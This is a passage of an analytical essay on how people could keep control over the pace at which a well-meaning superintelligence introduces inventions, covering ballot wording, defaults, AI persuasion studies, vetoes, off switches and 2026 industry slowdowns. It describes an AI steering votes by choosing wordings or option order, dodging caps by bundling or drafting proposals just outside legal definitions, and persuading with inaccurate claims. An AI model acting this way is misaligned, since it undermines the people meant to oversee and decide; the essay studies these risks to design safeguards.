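But somebody still has to decide which options go into the draw. Suppose the AI adds a second fast plan that everyone ranks just below the first. With four options in random order, medium's chance of winning rises from 33% to 42%, and slow's falls to 25%. The two fast plans still have a 33% chance between them. An AI could shift the odds this way unintentionally, by working out one idea in more detail than the others. A random order can also be a foolish one, for example if it puts the ageing treatment before the pension reform that people need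 to live with it.

If people controlled the schedule for proposals, they could choose a sensible order, and someone would be answerable for it. Joseph Cannon, Speaker of the US House of Representatives from 1903 to 1911, punished disloyal members by refusing to schedule their bills. In 1910 the House voted to remove him from the committee that controlled its agenda. The House could do this because he was one of its members and needed their votes, which is not true of a superintelligence.

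His example also shows that human agenda-setters abuse their position. Ali and colleagues cite research finding that chairs of congressional committees have disproportionate influence over policy, and that interest groups give more money to legislators with power over procedure. If a committee controlled the order in which a superintelligence's inventions reached the world, many people would try to influence it. The committee would also be limited to scheduling what the AI had chosen to propose.

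### Fixing what happens after a no

A law can also weaken the agenda-setter by limiting what voters lose if they reject a proposal. Oregon did this from 1987 to 1990, when a "safety net" let school districts keep at least the previous year's budget if voters turned down a new one. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter*, found that this sharply limited officials' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with a worse alternative. Their finding is the most direct evidence that any of these remedies works.

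Under a similar rule for pace, the current pace would continue if people rejected a proposal or had not yet decided. The default has to be the current pace rather than a fixed low one. When Romer and Rosenthal were writing, the US Congress was considering a law that would have required every federal programme to be reviewed from a budget of zero at least every five years. Its supporters wanted to cut waste, but Romer and Rosenthal warned that it could strengthen the agencies. Few members would let the defence budget fall to zero, so they might accept whatever the agency proposed.

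Temporary approvals could have the same effect on pace. On the same scale from 0 to 10, suppose people partly adapt to change, so that after each period the median voter wants a pace halfway between what she wanted before and what she has been living with. If every approval expires and the pace falls back to 2 unless people renew it, the AI can get a pace of 6 approved in the first vote, 8 in the second and 10 in the third. If each approved pace instead continues until people replace it, the AI can get 6 approved but nothing higher.

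Keeping the current pace when a proposal is rejected favours people who are content with that pace. For those who need the treatment, rejection means death, and no law can make that less of a threat. The 88-year-old woman would accept almost any terms the AI attached to an early release. A fixed reversion point protects people well against losing what they have, but gives them little protection when the AI is the only source of something they desperately want.

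A law also does not determine every consequence of a no vote. If people approve the treatment and then reject the pension reform, the old pension law stays in force but would bankrupt the pension funds. Parliament could prevent this by keeping the treatment out of clinics until a new pension law passes. Voters could then safely reject a bad reform, but opponents of the treatment could stop it just by blocking the pension law.

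## How wording, defaults and persuasion shape choices about speed

Even if people control the order of votes and the law fixes what happens after a no vote, somebody has to describe the choice. Suppose the world is to vote on whether to release the ageing treatment now or after the next round of elections. Supporters of an early release point out that about 3.6 million people will die of ageing for every month of delay. Opponents point out that rulers and judges who hold office for life could take the treatment before the next election, which may be impossible to reverse. Both arguments are true, and a voter who hears only one of them has a strong reason to vote for that side.

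Printing both facts on the ballot would help, but each fact can take several forms. The ballot could give the death toll as 3.6 million people a month or as about one person in 2,300 each month. The first sounds like a catastrophe, and the second like a risk many people would run for a few months. Somebody must choose which number to print and which fact comes first.

### The same choice in different words

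In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group could save 200 for certain or take a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, and 72% chose the certain option. Another group could let 400 die for certain or take a one-in-three chance that nobody would die. These are the same options, but only 22% of the second group chose the certain one.

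Psychologists often measure such effects by *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread within a group). Tversky and Kahneman found an effect of about 1.1. When researchers repeated the experiment in 2014 with more than 6,000 people, they found an effect of about 0.6. That is still large, since it would raise the share of people saying yes from 50% to about 73%.

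People in these experiments gambled more when thinking about deaths than when thinking about rescues. Releasing the treatment early is a gamble with pensions and politics, so a ballot worded in terms of lives lost by waiting might win more support for early release than one worded in terms of lives saved by acting. Nobody has tested this on a real vote about pace, and people may take more care over a real decision than over an imaginary disease.

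A single verb can also change how people answer. In a survey that Donald Rugg published in 1941, 62% of Americans said the country should not "allow" public speeches against democracy, but only 46% said it should "forbid" them. Chandrashekar and Fillon (2024) note in *Framing the Default*, citing earlier research, that people can express different preferences when asked which option they reject rather than which they choose. They add that researchers have seldom tested such influences together, although a real ballot always combines a wording, a deadline and a default.

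### How strong are defaults?

A default is what a person gets if she does nothing. Clinics could treat everyone over 60 who doesn't object, or only those who ask. The choice of default alters the pace of change without any vote. In a 2003 online experiment, Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked people whether they would be organ donors. Of those who had to opt in, 42% agreed, while 82% of those who had to opt out remained donors, close to the 79% who agreed when there was no default.

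Defaults are one kind of nudge, which changes how a choice is presented without removing any options. *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* describes the largest attempt to measure the effects of nudges, in which Mertens and colleagues combined more than 200 studies. But researchers are more likely to publish studies of nudges that worked than of nudges that failed. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same data to correct for this.

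| Kind of nudge | Example | Effect (*d*) before correction | Effect (*d*) after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All kinds | | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| Information | Telling people what their neighbours chose | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Structure | Changing the default | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| Assistance | Sending a reminder | 0.22 | 0.01 |

If half of people would otherwise say yes, an effect of 0.43 raises that to 67%, but an effect of 0.04 raises it only to 52%. The evidence on structure is inconclusive, and the effect could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 0.43. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) applied three other corrections in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* and got averages between −0.01 and 0.08, but they were less pessimistic about defaults. A separate review, *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge*, estimates the effect of defaults at 0.58,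 with a range from 0.17 to 1.00, from only 14 results.

Nudges also have smaller effects outside the laboratory. Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos found that nudges in academic papers raised the share of people doing what the designers wanted by an average of 8.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points in trials by two US government "nudge units". The government trials mostly changed letters and emails, and hardly any changed a default. The evidence that clever phrasing reliably changes real behaviour is therefore much weaker than the evidence that defaults matter, which is fairly good.

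A near-zero average effect is less reassuring about a superintelligence than about a civil servant, because the average can hide some nudges that work well and others that backfire, and a superintelligence may be better at picking the ones that work. Szaszi and colleagues report that if publication bias is severe, 95% of effects would lie within 1.00 of an average of 0.08. If an AI had twenty possible nudges whose effects varied that much, and knew in advance which would work best, it could expect an effect of about 1.0, enough to raise support from 50% to 84%. That estimate is probably too high, because some of the variation comes from publication bias itself and because the studies covered different decisions.

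### What happens when the AI can talk back

An AI can answer each voter's doubts in conversation, unlike a ballot, which is the same for everyone. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of AI persuasion involving 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model for nine minutes on average, and rated it again. The researchers compared participants' final ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation. Talking with a model moved people's ratings 41% to 52% more than reading a 200-word message it had written.

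The most effective instruction was to give people facts and evidence, which moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Appeals to people's moral values did worse than the plain instruction, and tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point.

The AI models' claims became less accurate as they became more persuasive. When the researchers told one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But the false claims may not have persuaded people. Telling another model to make facts up made its claims less accurate but not significantly more persuasive. An AI that never lied might therefore be almost as persuasive.

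Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI with skilled human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (June 2026). Across four experiments, 6,923 people had 18,978 text conversations without being told whether their partner was human. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, prepared for weeks and could win £1,000.

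| Human persuaders | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after eight hours of coaching | 4.1 |
| Professional fundraisers | 5.9 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote an average of 294 words in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across groups, persuasive effect correlated more strongly with the number of claims than with the number of accurate claims. Participants whose partner made more false claims were hardly more likely to suspect lying.

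The AI also persuaded people to give more money to charity. In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence, compared with a chat about something else.

Most of the persuasive effect wore off. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. In the later experiments, the AI's effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months. Temporary persuasion is less worrying when voters can change their minds at the next election, as they can on many political questions. But a vote to release the ageing treatment can't easily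 be undone, so even a week-long shift in opinion could affect people for centuries if the vote falls in that week.

### Suggestions that people do not notice

An AI can change people's views without arguing. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant set to favour one side. The assistant affected both what they wrote and the views they reported in a survey afterwards.

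Later experiments by Mor Naaman of Cornell University and his colleagues covered political questions such as the death penalty. If a participant typed "In my view", the assistant might complete the sentence with an argument for abolition. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that people who saw biased suggestions, including those who accepted none of them, ended almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale. About three-quarters of those who had AI help called the suggestions reasonable and balanced. A disclaimer like those on commercial chatbots didn't prevent the shift.

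*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a likely explanation. Participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but they could judge only the ideas the assistant showed them. A voter who uses an AI to help her write to her representative about the ageing treatment might agree with every sentence she sends, yet never think about judges who serve for life because the AI never mentioned them.

All these experiments measured small decisions, usually marks on a scale, soon after a brief exchange. Before a vote on pace, people would argue for months with relatives, colleagues and rival campaigns, and many would not want to discuss politics with an AI for fifteen minutes. Their initial opinions might also be harder to change if their own lives were at stake. But AI's advantage over human persuaders was larger among people who knew less about the issue, and everyone would know little about a superintelligence's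 inventions at first. The experiments show that the influence is real, but we can't use them to estimate how many votes it would change.

### Choosing the wording is choosing the answer

Suppose the AI has written two accurate ballots for the vote on releasing the treatment early. Both contain the same two facts, in a different order. The first opens with the monthly deaths, and the AI predicts that 64% will vote yes. The second opens with offices held for life, and it predicts 41%. If those predictions are right, the treatment comes out early only under the first ballot, so the AI settles the result when it decides which ballot to print. It hasn't lied or hidden anything, and it may not want a particular result.

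The argument depends on two conditions, one of which is that different accurate wordings lead to different decisions. If support ranged from 58% to 66% across all of them, the treatment would be released early whichever wording the AI printed.

The other condition is that the AI can predict the answers, though its predictions don't have to be very good. If its forecasts have a standard deviation of five points around the true result, the first ballot has a 99.7% chance of passing and the second less than 4%. With a standard deviation of twenty points, the chances are about 76% and 33%, so choosing the first ballot still more than doubles the chance of passing.

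Today's systems are much worse at predicting people's answers. In some of the 2025 persuasion experiments, one model wrote at least twelve replies at each turn and another picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This method added 2.3 points to the effect of open-source models and only about 0.6 to that of leading commercial ones. A superintelligence would presumably do better, but nobody knows how predictable people's answers are.

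The AI could try to print the most neutral ballot by using plain words and giving both facts equal space. That would rule out many bad ballots, but one fact has to come first, so both of these ballots would pass. It could instead print the ballot whose result best matches what people would decide after long reflection. But then the AI's forecast would determine the result, and the vote would add nothing.

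### Do human ballot drafters do the same?

People have long written slanted referendum questions. In 1995 Quebec's government, which wanted independence from Canada, asked voters whether the province should become sovereign after offering Canada a new partnership. Critics thought the mention of a partnership made independence sound less drastic. The government lost with 49.4% of the vote, and the Canadian parliament later passed a law that lets the House of Commons judge whether a province's question on secession is clear.

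The argument also applies to human governments. A government that privately tests ten questions and prints the most favourable has gone some way towards choosing the answer, and voters would be right to object if they found out. But human drafters often guess wrong, and opponents of the proposal can hire equally skilled people. A superintelligence would predict voters' answers better, and the opponents may have nobody of equal ability.

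Independent bodies can check human drafters. In 2015 British ministers proposed a yes-or-no question on whether the United Kingdom should remain a member of the European Union. The Electoral Commission tested the question on members of the public and warned that it might seem to favour remaining, so the final ballot offered "remain" and "leave". Courts can also annul a vote, as Switzerland's highest court did in 2019 with a referendum on taxing married couples, because the government had told voters that 80,000 couples paid extra tax when the real number was 454,000. The court would have had much weaker grounds if every number had been right and the government had merely put the most useful one first.

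### Rival briefings and human-written questions

One remedy is to give voters a briefing from each side. The two should be the same length, since the number of claims seems to matter so much. The AI shouldn't write both, because it could make one weaker without saying anything false. Hackenburg and colleagues tested one persuader at a time in both sets of experiments, so their results don't show how far two opposed briefings would cancel each other out. Two briefings can also leave out a third view, such as treating people over 80 first. *Reactive Writers* found that people can only judge the ideas they come across.

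People could also limit how much the AI says. The evidence for this is unusually direct, because an AI held to human length and speed did only about as well as coached debaters. Those debaters still moved opinions by almost ten points. Such a limit would bring the AI down to the level of the best human advocates, who can still swing a close vote.

A committee of people could write the question. The writing experiments suggest that they should finish a draft before they consult the AI. Naaman himself turns to AI only after he has written down his own thoughts. The committee could then ask the AI to find factual errors, and publish every correction it proposed. The committee would still depend on the AI to explain what the treatment does. The AI also shouldn't choose the members, because if it could predict what each possible committee would write, it could choose the wording by choosing the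 committee.

### Counting only answers that survive rewording

A stricter remedy is to treat the public as having decided only if its answer stays the same under several accurate wordings of the question. People can test this without matching the AI's intelligence, by showing each wording to a different random sample of voters and comparing the results.

In the example, support is 64% under one wording and 41% under the other, so at least 23% of people would change their answer. If nobody changes in the opposite direction, 41% would say yes to both ballots, 36% would say no to both, and 23% would answer according to which fact came first. Neither the firm supporters nor the firm opponents make up half of voters. Several rules for handling this split sound fair.

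| Rule | Calculation | Early release? |
|---|---|---|
| A majority must say yes under both wordings | 64% and 41% | No |
| Average the two wordings | 52.5% | Yes |
| Average them with a third wording that gets 44% | 49.7% | No |
| Count only people who give the same answer to both | 41% against 36% | Yes |

Averaging answers across wordings gives power to whoever chooses the wordings. Counting only firm answers is closer to Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which gives less weight to self-contradictory wishes. That seems to favour the 41%, but he also wanted a stricter standard for bringing something about than for preventing it, which could favour the 36%.

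Requiring a majority under every wording prevents supporters from winning with one clever phrase, but it favours whatever happens when people haven't decided. If the treatment is withheld until they decide, opponents can block it with a single accurate wording that gets only 49% support. They could write hundreds of wordings to find one, so each side should submit the same small number, and a human panel should check them for accuracy.

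The samples also have to be large. Suppose 52% of the population supports release under each of ten wordings. If 1,000 people see each wording, the chance that all ten samples show a majority is only about one in three, because sampling error will probably push at least one below 50%. With 10,000 people per wording, all ten will almost certainly show a majority.

When the test fails, people could take the result as a reason to keep talking. The 23% might settle on an answer once they had heard both facts often enough that the order no longer mattered. If the gap between the two wordings fell from 23 points to 3 over a few months, that would be some evidence that people had made up their minds, and nobody would have to rely on the AI's claim that they had. A second round would also reveal opinions that had lasted only a few weeks. But each extra month would mean another 3.6 million deaths,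 and the 88-year-old woman might not live to see the second round.

Passing the test doesn't prove that the answer is good. People may give the same answer every time because the AI left the same fact out of every wording, or because it spent the previous year talking to voters about the treatment.

### An AI that keeps quiet

Yudkowsky wanted a more drastic remedy, an AI that neither argues with people nor shows its reasoning, so that they keep thinking for themselves. When a reader asked what would happen if someone disagreed with CEV, he speculated that the AI might answer with "complete silence". He thought a person who argued with a forecast of her own wiser self would be inventing reasons to reject a good answer.

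He needed to make his own decisions so that he could one day "grow up and vote", and until then he wanted an AI that would "shut up and help". He wasn't asking people to defer to the AI. He said coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would have no moral authority, and that he would feel no obligation to change his opinions to match it.

Silence would prevent the kind of persuasion that Hackenburg and colleagues measured, since an AI that never speaks can't put 37 claims into a conversation. But people can't vote on the ageing treatment unless somebody tells them that it exists and what it does, so an AI that needs their approval has to describe what they are approving. CEV could keep quiet because it would act on predicted wishes without first asking people to vote.

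An AI that withholds its reasons is also hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's wish for a world whose rules people can understand, predict and use. The two are compatible as long as people only live under the rules. A pension fund can plan around "three years after approval" without knowing why the AI chose three, just as engineers can use gravity without knowing why it exists. But people who want to change three years to one need to know what the other two years are for. If the AI won't tell them, they must work it out themselves or leave the rule alone. Yudkowsky might reply that working it out is how they would grow up. That answer is reasonable for a rule about school timetables, but harder to accept when millions of people die each month while others are learning.

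The AI could take a middle course between arguing and staying silent by answering factual questions in public, giving everyone the same answers and making no recommendation. Before each vote, it could also give a court its sealed forecast of the result under every wording the panel had accepted. The court would open the forecasts after the vote. If they were 64% under one wording and 41% under another, people would know that the order of two sentences had probably decided the result, and they could vote again before the clinics opened.

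## Limits on speed that people could set in advance

People could write limits on speed into law before the AI has proposed anything. They could require a second vote before the clinics open, for example. They could also cap the number of changes, require a waiting period before each one, give each one an expiry date, or give somebody the power to stop it. They would have to write these rules without knowing what the AI will invent.

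### Twelve major changes a year

Suppose a law allows twelve major changes a year, and the AI has 300 inventions ready every year. How much the law slows the AI depends on which changes count as major.

| Definition of "major" | Inventions that qualify | Held back each year |
|---|---|---|
| Needs a new law | 60 | 48 |
| Affects at least a tenth of the world's people | 24 | 12 |
| Cannot be undone | 5 | 0 |

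Under the last definition, all 300 inventions go ahead. A court or panel would have to apply the definition, and its rulings could matter more than the number twelve.

The AI could also design its proposals to fall just outside the definition of a major change. People aged 65 or older make up just over a tenth of the world, so offering the ageing treatment to all of them would count as major under the second definition. Offering it to everyone over 67 probably would not, and the AI could lower the age later.

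Bundling defeats the cap even more easily. If 60 inventions need new laws, the AI can propose them in twelve packages of five, and they all arrive in the same year. Most US states try to prevent bundling by limiting each bill to a single subject, but judges disagree about what a single subject is. In 1982 California's Supreme Court upheld, by four votes to three, an initiative that changed the law on bail, sentencing, plea bargaining and school safety, because all of it concerned victims of crime. A similarly lenient judge could let a well-meaning AI bundle any of its inventions because they all concern human welfare.

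A panel could instead score each change for the disruption it causes and limit the AI to a set number of points a year. Five changes in one package would then use as many points as five separate ones. But the disruption from several changes can be more or less than the sum of their scores. The ageing treatment and a pension reform are less disruptive together than the treatment is alone, while two new kinds of weapon might be far more disruptive together than separately. The panel would have to judge combinations as well, and would probably need the AI to explain them.

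### Waiting for a second parliament

Several constitutions require a waiting period and a second vote for amendments. Sweden's parliament must pass a constitutional amendment twice, with a general election in between, and must normally receive the proposal at least nine months before that election. The election date determines how long the wait is, so no official has to judge whether people have thought for long enough.

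If elections are held every four years, a proposal that could arrive at any time would wait two years and nine months on average for the election. If every country applied this rule to the ageing treatment, about 118 million people would die of ageing during an average wait.

Requiring two votes filters out lucky results. Suppose support on each voting day differs from its usual level by a random amount, with a standard deviation of three points. A change with 48% support then has a 25% chance of winning one vote but only a 6% chance of winning two. The rule also blocks many changes that most people want. With 52% support, the chance of passing falls from 75% with one vote to 56% with two.

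A long wait also gives the effects of persuasion time to fade. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, more than half of the AI's effect on opinions had worn off after a month. But an AI that kept talking to voters between the two votes could renew the effect, so the law would have to limit its campaigning too.

The second vote is less useful when everything else changes quickly. At twenty times today's pace, four years would bring as much change as eighty do now. The second parliament might vote on a proposal that no longer makes sense, and if it amended the text, the wait would start again.

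Governments also like to have a way to skip the wait. Finland has a similar two-parliament rule, but if five-sixths of the votes cast declare an amendment urgent, the same parliament can pass it. In 2018 Finland used this procedure to weaken the constitutional protection of private communications so that intelligence agencies could have broader powers. An AI with a treatment that could save 118,000 lives a day would have a very good case for using such an exception.

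### Trials and expiry dates

A trial lets people judge a change after living with it. Stockholm charged drivers to enter and leave the city centre from January to July 2006, then stopped charging and held a referendum in September. Most residents had opposed the charge beforehand, but a majority of the city's voters chose to bring it back. They had recently lived both with and without the charge, and because it had already ended, a no vote would have left things as they were.

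An expiry date ends a change unless people renew it. In 1965 the British Parliament abolished the death penalty for murder for five years, and in 1969 it made the abolition permanent. But renewal can become a habit. Parliament brought back income tax in 1842 as a temporary measure, and the tax still lapses every year unless Parliament renews it, which it always does. The US Congress gave sixteen sections of the Patriot Act an expiry date in 2001 and made fourteen of them permanent in 2006.

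Expiry dates also create work. Suppose a country adopts twelve changes a year, each for five years, and renews every change for another five years each time it expires. In the twenty-first year, it has 48 renewals to consider as well as twelve new changes. With 3,000 changes a year, it would have 12,000 renewals to consider that year, and hardly anyone would read them.

Some changes would outlast a time limit set on them. If the ageing treatment is a single injection, parliament can close the clinics but can't make treated people age again. If it requires a dose every year, parliament could end it, but only by making patients start ageing again. Few members would vote for that, so a five-year trial would be permanent in practice.

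People could still make some of the consequences reversible. Before the trial begins, they could replace life terms for judges with eighteen-year terms and make pension contracts open to later changes. Mistakes about courts or pensions could then be corrected, even though the treatment itself would be permanent. This works only for consequences that somebody has foreseen, and rulers who hold office for life may refuse to cooperate.

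### When stopping is easier than starting

Since some mistakes are permanent, people might want to make stopping a change easier than starting one. Yudkowsky built the same preference into his early rules. For example, a change might need approval from five public bodies, any of which could stop it. Suppose each body would wrongly block 10% of good changes and wrongly approve half of bad ones. If they judge independently, a bad change has a 3% chance of passing, but a good one has only a 59% chance. With twenty such bodies, a good change would have a 12% chance.

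Poland went much further. From the mid-1600s, any member of its parliament could end the session and cancel everything it had passed. Foreign governments bribed members to do this. During the thirty-year reign of Augustus III, only one session passed any laws.

Stopping a superintelligence's changes could do far more harm than stopping an ordinary law. People would go on dying of ageing, and Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, point out that even if nobody lived longer, people who died before the AI's other benefits arrived would miss a much better standard of living. They also want much more effort to go into preventing AI from destroying humanity, which is the usual reason for having a brake. When the AI is known to be well-meaning, a brake still protects people from mistakes and unwanted changes, but that protection may not justify as many deaths.

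If a stop expires automatically, a mistaken one does less harm. Britain's House of Lords can delay most bills by about a year but can't block them permanently. Similarly, any of the five bodies might be able to stop a change for 30 days, and a longer stop would require a vote in parliament. If one of them stopped the ageing treatment worldwide by mistake, about 3.5 million people would die of ageing in those 30 days. The law would have to prevent the other four from then stopping it in turn, because five consecutive stops would bring the total to almost 18 million deaths.

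The limit would also have to define "stop". If patients need a dose every year, closing the clinics would take away a treatment they already rely on. Turning away only new patients would avoid this, but survival would then depend on who joined the queue first.

### The Last Judge

Yudkowsky considered letting one person, a "Last Judge", stop a superintelligence before its programmers set it irrevocably in motion. The judge, someone unusually tolerant and broad-minded, would look at the future the superintelligence predicted and answer yes or no. Yudkowsky wasn't sure the design would need a judge. His general rule was to trust nothing until it had proved better at its job than the programmers, so the AI would first have to beat them at checking whether an AI works properly.

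He worried that the judge might reject a good future because it looked strange. He was certain that something about it would horrify people today. He made this point with his comparison to the Americans of 1800 and by asking whether the past should have a veto over the future. But the horror might be justified. In one of his examples, the judge sees grieving parents whose babies have not grown into human adults, along with wise-sounding arguments that this respected the babies' wishes. He thought that if he wrote down ten such questions, he would get some of them wrong.

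A fast pace of change makes the veto easier to defend. At today's pace, nobody now alive will have to live in the world of two centuries from now. At twenty times today's pace, that much change takes ten years, so the people horrified by the prediction will live through the change themselves. They have a much better claim to refuse it than Americans of 1800 have to refuse our way of life.

Yudkowsky thought the programmers should be able to refuse to continue, but should not adjust a running AI to get a future they preferred, because that would amount to taking over the world. He wrote, "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." He expected the programmers to eventually make a last decision, after which they would have no special role and no off switch. Until then, he wrote, saying no would leave humanity no worse off than before. That is true, but if the AI has a treatment for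 ageing ready, saying no means that people keep dying of ageing.

If a judge can use an off switch repeatedly, she can choose among futures by rejecting each one until she sees one she likes. Yudkowsky therefore thought the programmers should get about three tries. He measured this influence in bits, where a single yes or no is one bit, a choice among three options is about 1.6, and a choice among sixteen is four. He thought anyone who needed sixteen tries should rethink the whole strategy.

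The same thing could happen with pace. On the scale from 0 to 10, a judge who could refuse every month might reject 10, then 9, then 8, until the AI offered the 4 that she wanted. A law could limit her to three refusals, but lawmakers would have to decide what happens after the third. If the AI can go ahead anyway, it can save the pace it prefers for last. If it has to stop for good, the judge can use that threat to get the pace she wants.

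Twelve judges might be better than one. Suppose each has a 20% chance of rejecting a good future. If all twelve must say yes, they approve it only 7% of the time, but if seven are enough, they approve it 98% of the time. These figures hold only if the judges' mistakes are independent, but people who grew up in the same century share many prejudices. The judges would also all rely on the same preview from the AI, which someone has to make short enough for people to read.

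### How people tried to slow AI in 2026

*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement from 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI research. The employees wrote that each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world had no way to slow everyone down together.

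In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called for slower progress so that safety work could keep up. He wanted companies to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. He also wanted companies and democratic governments to agree on limits, and those governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He did not want to halt training, and he knew that delay can do harm, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

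NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models that month, at what the company called a "real competitive cost". On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

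Companies have set more limits since October. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Anthropic has postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January, and may delay it further. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models, its most advanced ones. For 14 days after training such a model, Anthropic will not use it to make future models more capable.

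In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposes that legislation include a speed limit of this kind and recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, his plan would let a government agency extend the wait and have it set ability thresholds that models could not pass without matching improvements in safety. Amodei gives no numbers for the thresholds, and describes Anthropic's own measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

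| Limit | Who chose it | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's September pause | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's training delay and 14-day wait | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| White House accord | The president and six companies | No court |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | Proposed by Amodei | A government agency, if Congress passes a law |

So the companies chose the limits that slowed them, and could also lift them. Outside evaluators can report a broken promise but can't stop a company. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that evaluators haven't received all the access companies promised, partly because companies want to protect trade secrets. He also asks who would check the risk reports that Amodei wants the law to require, since a company could follow the rule's wording and still reveal very little.

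Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls a 14-day wait for each model generation hopelessly inadequate. He considers a case in which six more generations of Claude follow after AI begins to improve itself. Waiting 14 days for each would add up to 84 days, and waiting 60 to 90 days for each would add up to 12 to 18 months. Both totals are upper limits on the time gained, because a company can do other useful work while it waits. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligence.

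Competition makes any of these limits harder to keep. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models. If American companies held back each new model for six more months, Chinese companies would have to wait longer to learn from it, so the gap might hardly change. Such a delay would slow AI's effect on people's lives without slowing invention. Limits on computing power or automated research would slow invention, and ChinaTalk expects that the United States would then lose part of its lead, though probably not all.

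### Why a finished superintelligence is a different case

The main reason for slowing AI development in 2026 was that nobody knew how to make much more powerful systems safe. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger. If a superintelligence is known to be well-meaning, that research has succeeded. The main remaining reason for delay is to give people time to deliberate, which Amodei also mentions.

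Enforcement would also differ. Governments can slow AI companies by controlling chips, data centres and permission to train models. They may have no way to force a superintelligence to wait, but a well-meaning one might obey a rule voluntarily. If it had no rivals, nobody would have to fear falling behind by obeying. The competition that made the limits of 2026 so fragile might then disappear, but people would depend far more on the AI's willingness to keep its word.

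OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, also published on 30 November, comes closest to addressing the case of a well-meaning AI. It proposes limiting how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits would apply even to an AI whose aims fully match what people want, because people might still lose control of their future. They could rise as people come to trust safety measures and become more capable themselves. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that society will have to decide how much smarter than people it wants AI to be, but did not say how it should decide.

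OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, which shows how well a language model predicts text. A perplexity of eight means the model's uncertainty about the next word or piece of a word is about the same as in a choice among eight equally likely ones. An inspector could check that number, but it is a poor measure of pace, because an AI held at one level of ability could still send a parliament 3,000 proposals a year. Nobody has a similar measure of how fast life is changing, so a cap on pace still has to rely on a vague word like "major".

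### Rules written before anyone knows what is coming

People who set a limit before the inventions exist can't design it to help or block a particular one, and a superintelligence can't yet influence the wording. Both are good reasons to respect the limit later. But they also can't know which benefits the limit will delay or prevent. Under a cap of twelve, the ageing treatment might get no more priority than a new railway.

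Thomas Jefferson thought no generation had the right to bind the next. In 1789 he calculated from mortality tables that about half the adults alive at any time would be dead within nineteen years, and he proposed that every constitution and law should expire after that period. James Madison replied that people might be left with no government if they failed to agree on renewing it by the deadline.

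The ageing treatment would change Jefferson's calculation. If people's yearly risk of death fell to 1 in 1,400, as in Bostrom's model, half of them would still be alive after 970 years. The people who set a limit would then have to live under it, so the limit would be less like rule by the dead. But they could keep voting for centuries to preserve it, against the wishes of everyone born since.

A rule that requires two votes on a change, with an election between them, gives people a chance to change their minds whatever the AI invents. A yearly cap on changes is harder to set in advance, because nobody can know whether twelve is too many or too few. A constitution could therefore make the two-vote rule hard to change and let people revise the cap regularly.

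The constitution could keep the AI from setting its own limit by letting only people propose a new cap, fixing the dates of the reviews, and restricting how far each review can move the cap. If reviews took place every four years and could at most double or halve the cap, a cap of 12 could rise to 24 after four years, 48 after eight and 96 after twelve. One persuasive campaign could not abolish the limit. If people failed to agree at a review, the old cap would stay in force, so Madison's gap would not arise.

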